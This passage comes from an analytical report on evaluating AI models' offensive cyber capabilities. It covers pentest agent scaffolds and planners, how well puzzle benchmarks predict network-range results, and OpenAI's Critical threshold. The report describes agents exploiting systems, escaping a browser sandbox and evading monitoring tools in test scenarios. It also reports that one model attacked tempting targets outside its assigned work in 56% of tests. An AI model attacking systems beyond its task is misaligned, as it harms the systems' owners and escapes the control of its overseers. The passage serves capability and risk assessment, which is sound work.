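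| Best older scaffold, GPT-5.2 | 61% | 9 | 2 |
| Best older scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 8 | 2 |

These scores appear to be the best of three trials. Opus 4.5 with PentestGPT v2 averaged 89% on the web challenges. The tests seem to agree about the models, since Gemini 3 Pro comes last or ties for last on all of them. But a network of five servers is too small to show a gap as small as the six points between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

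The tests rank scaffolds differently. In an earlier round with GPT-5, Cochise came third of five scaffolds on the web challenges and last on the machines, but first on GOAD, so choosing a scaffold by its puzzle score would have missed the best one for that network. Cochise led on GOAD by only one server, though it did so with all four models in that round.

Deng and colleagues also built up their own scaffold one part at a time, using GPT-5.2.

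| Setup | Web challenges solved | Machines taken | GOAD servers taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command line and a simple prompt | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With documented interfaces to 38 security tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With a planner that estimates difficulty | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With a store of findings outside the transcript | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The complete scaffold added about 31 percentage points on both the web challenges and the machines, and 40 on GOAD. The tools accounted for 14 of the 31 points on the web challenges and none of the 40 on GOAD.

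With the same model as in the first row, the four older scaffolds solved 50–61% of the web challenges and took over seven to nine machines and one or two servers. The model did about as well with only a command line, which fits Peng and colleagues' finding that general-purpose coding agents outscored most specialised scaffolds.

### Failures of tool use and failures of planning

Deng and colleagues explain the pattern with their two types of failure. Of the 200 failed attempts they examined, 42% were failures of tool use and 58% were failures of planning. In the planning failures, the agent forgot something it had found (18% of all 200 attempts), committed too early to one route (16%), explored without ever attacking (12%), or completed separate stages without connecting them (12%).

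They trace the planning failures to one cause, which is that agents can't tell whether a line of attack needs three more steps or thirty. Their planner therefore gives each route a difficulty score:

*difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)*

*H* is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, rescaled against the other routes. *E* is the strength of the evidence for the route, *C* is the share of the model's working memory already in use, and *S* is the success rate on that route so far. All four run from 0 to 1. The agent attacks below 0.3, gathers more information above 0.6, and leaves the choice to the model in between. The planner drops a route that stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

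On one hard practice machine, the original PentestGPT tried 47 times to crack a password without reconsidering its approach. The new version stopped after repeated failures and found another way past the login.

The results don't cleanly separate puzzles as tests of tool use from networks as tests of planning. On the web challenges, which typically take one to three steps, the planner and the store of findings together added 17 points, more than the tools did. Deng and colleagues added the parts in only one order, so the zero gain from tools on GOAD means that better tools alone were not enough. The planner might have achieved little there without them.

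### The lag of open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI compared open-weight and closed models by matching each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and counting the months between their releases. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

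DeepSeek V4-Pro shows the same pattern. It matched Opus 4.5, then five months old, on narrow tasks, but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, then seven months old, on The Last Ones.

AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. The way it calculates the lag is another reason for caution, because moving from Opus 4.6 (February 2026) back to Opus 4.5 (November 2025) lengthens the lag from four months to seven. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.5 completes an average of about 11 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. One hard step in between could account for most of that difference.

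Still, both open models did worse on the range than their puzzle scores suggested. They may be worse at long attacks. Their developers may also have trained them heavily on puzzles, which could raise scores even on unseen private tasks. The scaffold may also have suited them poorly, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and a poor fit could hurt performance more in a long attack than in a short one. The range's larger token budget is a less likely explanation, because each open model still matched the same closed ones when AISI reran the full narrow suite with 50 million tokens per task.

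### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on three suites

Irregular, a commercial evaluator with private test suites, worked with OpenAI to test two generations of OpenAI's models on short tasks, multi-stage scenarios and current commercial products.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
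| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber (current products) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

GPT-6 Astra did better on every row, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The gain was six points on the network-attack tasks, while success on the long scenarios more than doubled. On FrontierCyber, the gain was largest on the challenges that Irregular had predicted to be easy, from 14% to 63%. It was smaller on the medium challenges (15% to 30%) and the hard ones (17% to 39%), and neither model solved any in the elite tier.

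Small gains on single tasks can produce a large gain on a chain of them. If a scenario were a series of network-attack tasks, a model with a 94% success rate on each would complete a chain of about 21 tasks 27% of the time. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra, which never failed a network-attack task, should have completed every scenario, but it failed 41% of its scenario attempts.

The scenarios must therefore contain something that the short network-attack tasks don't, perhaps just harder steps. According to Irregular, the scenarios also include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, so weak evasion could explain some of the failures. But evasion can't explain the improvement between the two models, because their evasion scores were almost identical.

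GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so it evidently had every skill those nine required. It succeeded on them about two-thirds of the time, and its failures were due to unreliability. That could come from bad luck on hard steps, poor planning, or trouble keeping track of a long attack.

### Whether puzzle scores predict range scores

Puzzle scores predict range scores when the gap between models is large. UK AISI and CAISI found the same order on ExploitBench and The Last Ones, with GLM-5.2 behind Kimi K3 and both behind the leading American models. This agreement is not strong evidence that the two tests measure the same skills, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything and would rank similarly even on tests of quite different skills.

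Models with similar puzzle scores are a better test of whether puzzles and ranges agree. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 were level on narrow tasks but five steps apart on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were within three points of each other on AISI's expert tasks, but AISI found that the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the most extreme case. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, though they were only six points apart on Irregular's network-attack tasks.

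This is partly because GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on those tasks, so no model could have beaten it by much. The expert tasks left more room for improvement, since both models failed them more than a quarter of the time. However, ten attempts at a range are too few to establish that a gap of three completions reflects a real difference between the models.

Some evaluators nevertheless combine different tests into one number. UK AISI and CAISI estimate a model's overall cyber capability with a method based on *item response theory*, which comes from school testing. In its simplest form, each model has an ability *a*, each task has a difficulty *d*, and the chance of success is:

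*P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))*

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every extra 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. The method lets evaluators compare models that attempted different tasks, but this simple form assumes that a single ability explains every result. The two institutes estimated Kimi K3's ability from ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error. That margin accounts for the small number of tasks, but it would not account for Kimi K3 being better at crossing networks than at writing exploits. Such a difference is plausible because Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws but still completed The Last Ones once.

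### Whether ranges measure endurance

Irregular argues that combining skills over a long operation is a separate ability. The open models' weaker range results and GPT-6 Astra's failed scenarios are consistent with this. One possible explanation is that models become less accurate as their working memory fills. In a controlled test by Deng and colleagues, a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when its working memory was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

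The same model's results vary too much between long ranges, though, for endurance to be a single ability. GPT-5.6 Sol usually completed The Last Ones but never completed Doing Life, and the first version of Mythos Preview sometimes completed The Last Ones but got stuck in the office section of Cooling Tower. A network's contents seem to matter at least as much as the length of the attack.

RangeBench's results also suggest that endurance is not the main difference, since its agents did better on the second and third machines than on the first. Endurance also depends partly on the scaffold. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, an agent using the same model compromised one more GOAD server when it stored its findings outside the transcript. So there is good evidence that ranges measure something puzzles miss, but not that it is mainly endurance.

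### Why a stalled attempt is ambiguous

On GOAD, PentestGPT v2 compromised the same four of five servers in all three trials. It identified the attack it needed for the fifth but ran out of tokens before carrying it out. Its score would have been the same if it had never found that attack.

The other failure was on the one practice machine the agent could not compromise, which runs a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent tried three times, the route's difficulty score rose, and the planner dropped the route. Deng and colleagues conclude that this machine required creative reasoning. With no documented attack to follow, the agent would have had to invent one. They argue that better tools or a larger reference library can't solve this kind of problem. But the agent gave up early, and the transcript can't show whether more persistence would have worked.

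An experiment could separate these explanations. Suppose an agent keeps stalling at step 12 of a range. Evaluators save a copy of the network just before that step and start 40 runs from it, each with the same number of tokens. In 20 runs the agent continues with its own long history, and in the other 20 a fresh copy of the model gets a short, accurate list of what the first agent had found.

If the two groups succeed two and three times, the model probably lacks the skill for step 12, or the scaffold lacks a tool. If they succeed four and 15 times, the model has the skill and the long history is the problem. The list has to include the useless findings too. Otherwise it would show the fresh agent which login matters, and choosing the right login may be what the first agent couldn't do.

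Mathur reports that AISI plans to start some agents inside the next version of Zero Energy. The plan doesn't go this far, because those agents would still have to carry out most of the attack.

### What a pass and a failure support

The table assumes that evaluators have ruled out cheating, refusals and faulty tasks.

| Kind of test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
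| Narrow puzzle | The model has the skill when someone points it at the right target | The model or its scaffold lacks something this task needs; an attack on a network may not need it |
| Single machine or known vulnerability | It can attack this kind of software once it knows where to look | A real limit at this budget, if someone has shown that the target can be exploited |
| Range with a planted path | It can connect many steps on a network that has a way through | It stopped at a certain point, for reasons that need a further test |
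| Hardened range | It can find a route that nobody planned, past these particular protections | Very little, until somebody else finds a route |
| Live network | It can find real weaknesses in one organisation at one time | Little by itself; more if people found flaws there that it missed |

A model that passes a harder kind of test may still fail one that looks easier. Kimi K3 crossed a weakly defended network but could not write a full exploit for a browser engine.

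Puzzles still work well as a cheap first filter. A model that fails most beginner tasks is very unlikely to cross a network of 20 machines, so evaluators can reasonably skip the range for that model. The filter should test basic skills that nearly every route through a range requires, because a filter built on browser exploits would have excluded Kimi K3. A model that passes should still be tested on the range, since its puzzle score poorly predicts how far it would get.

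### How developers use the results

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches the level if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Because the first condition concerns products rather than operations, a model can be rated Critical without ever having moved through a network.

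GPT-5.6 Sol received the lower "High" rating, according to OpenAI, although it had completed The Last Ones in most of its attempts. This is consistent with the definition, because The Last Ones isn't hardened and a long attack on a weak network doesn't count towards either condition.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had met the threshold. The evidence it gave is nearly all about exploits:

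- GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen solutions in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. There the model achieved code execution far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens, and used two previously unknown flaws along the way.
- In assessments led by experts, it attacked a hardened browser, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine.
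- It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't quite meet the definition as worded. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems. The definition also excludes human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the experts steered the model. Irregular was more cautious because it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two accounts may differ because of the targets, the effort spent or the experts' help.

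OpenAI was probably right not to wait for complete proof, because underrating a model could put a dangerous tool into general use, which is worse than the some delay and inconvenience to legitimate users that overrating it would cause. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

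Evidence for the second condition came on 1 December, three months after OpenAI's decision, when AISI published the Zero Energy results. Zero Energy matches the condition closely, since the agents had only an objective and a hardened network with no planted route. By the time those results came out, OpenAI had also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A range that takes months to build can easily be ready only after the decision it would have informed, so developers have a practical reason to rely on exploit tests and expert assessments.

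OpenAI also used puzzles to test whether a model would attack tempting targets instead of doing its assigned work. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and placed such targets in the surrounding infrastructure. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra is the more capable model, so a capability score from a puzzle or a range would have been a poor guide to this risk.

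Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives little weight to Cybench because both that model and Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated it. On AISI's range, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none, but two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about one time in five by chance.
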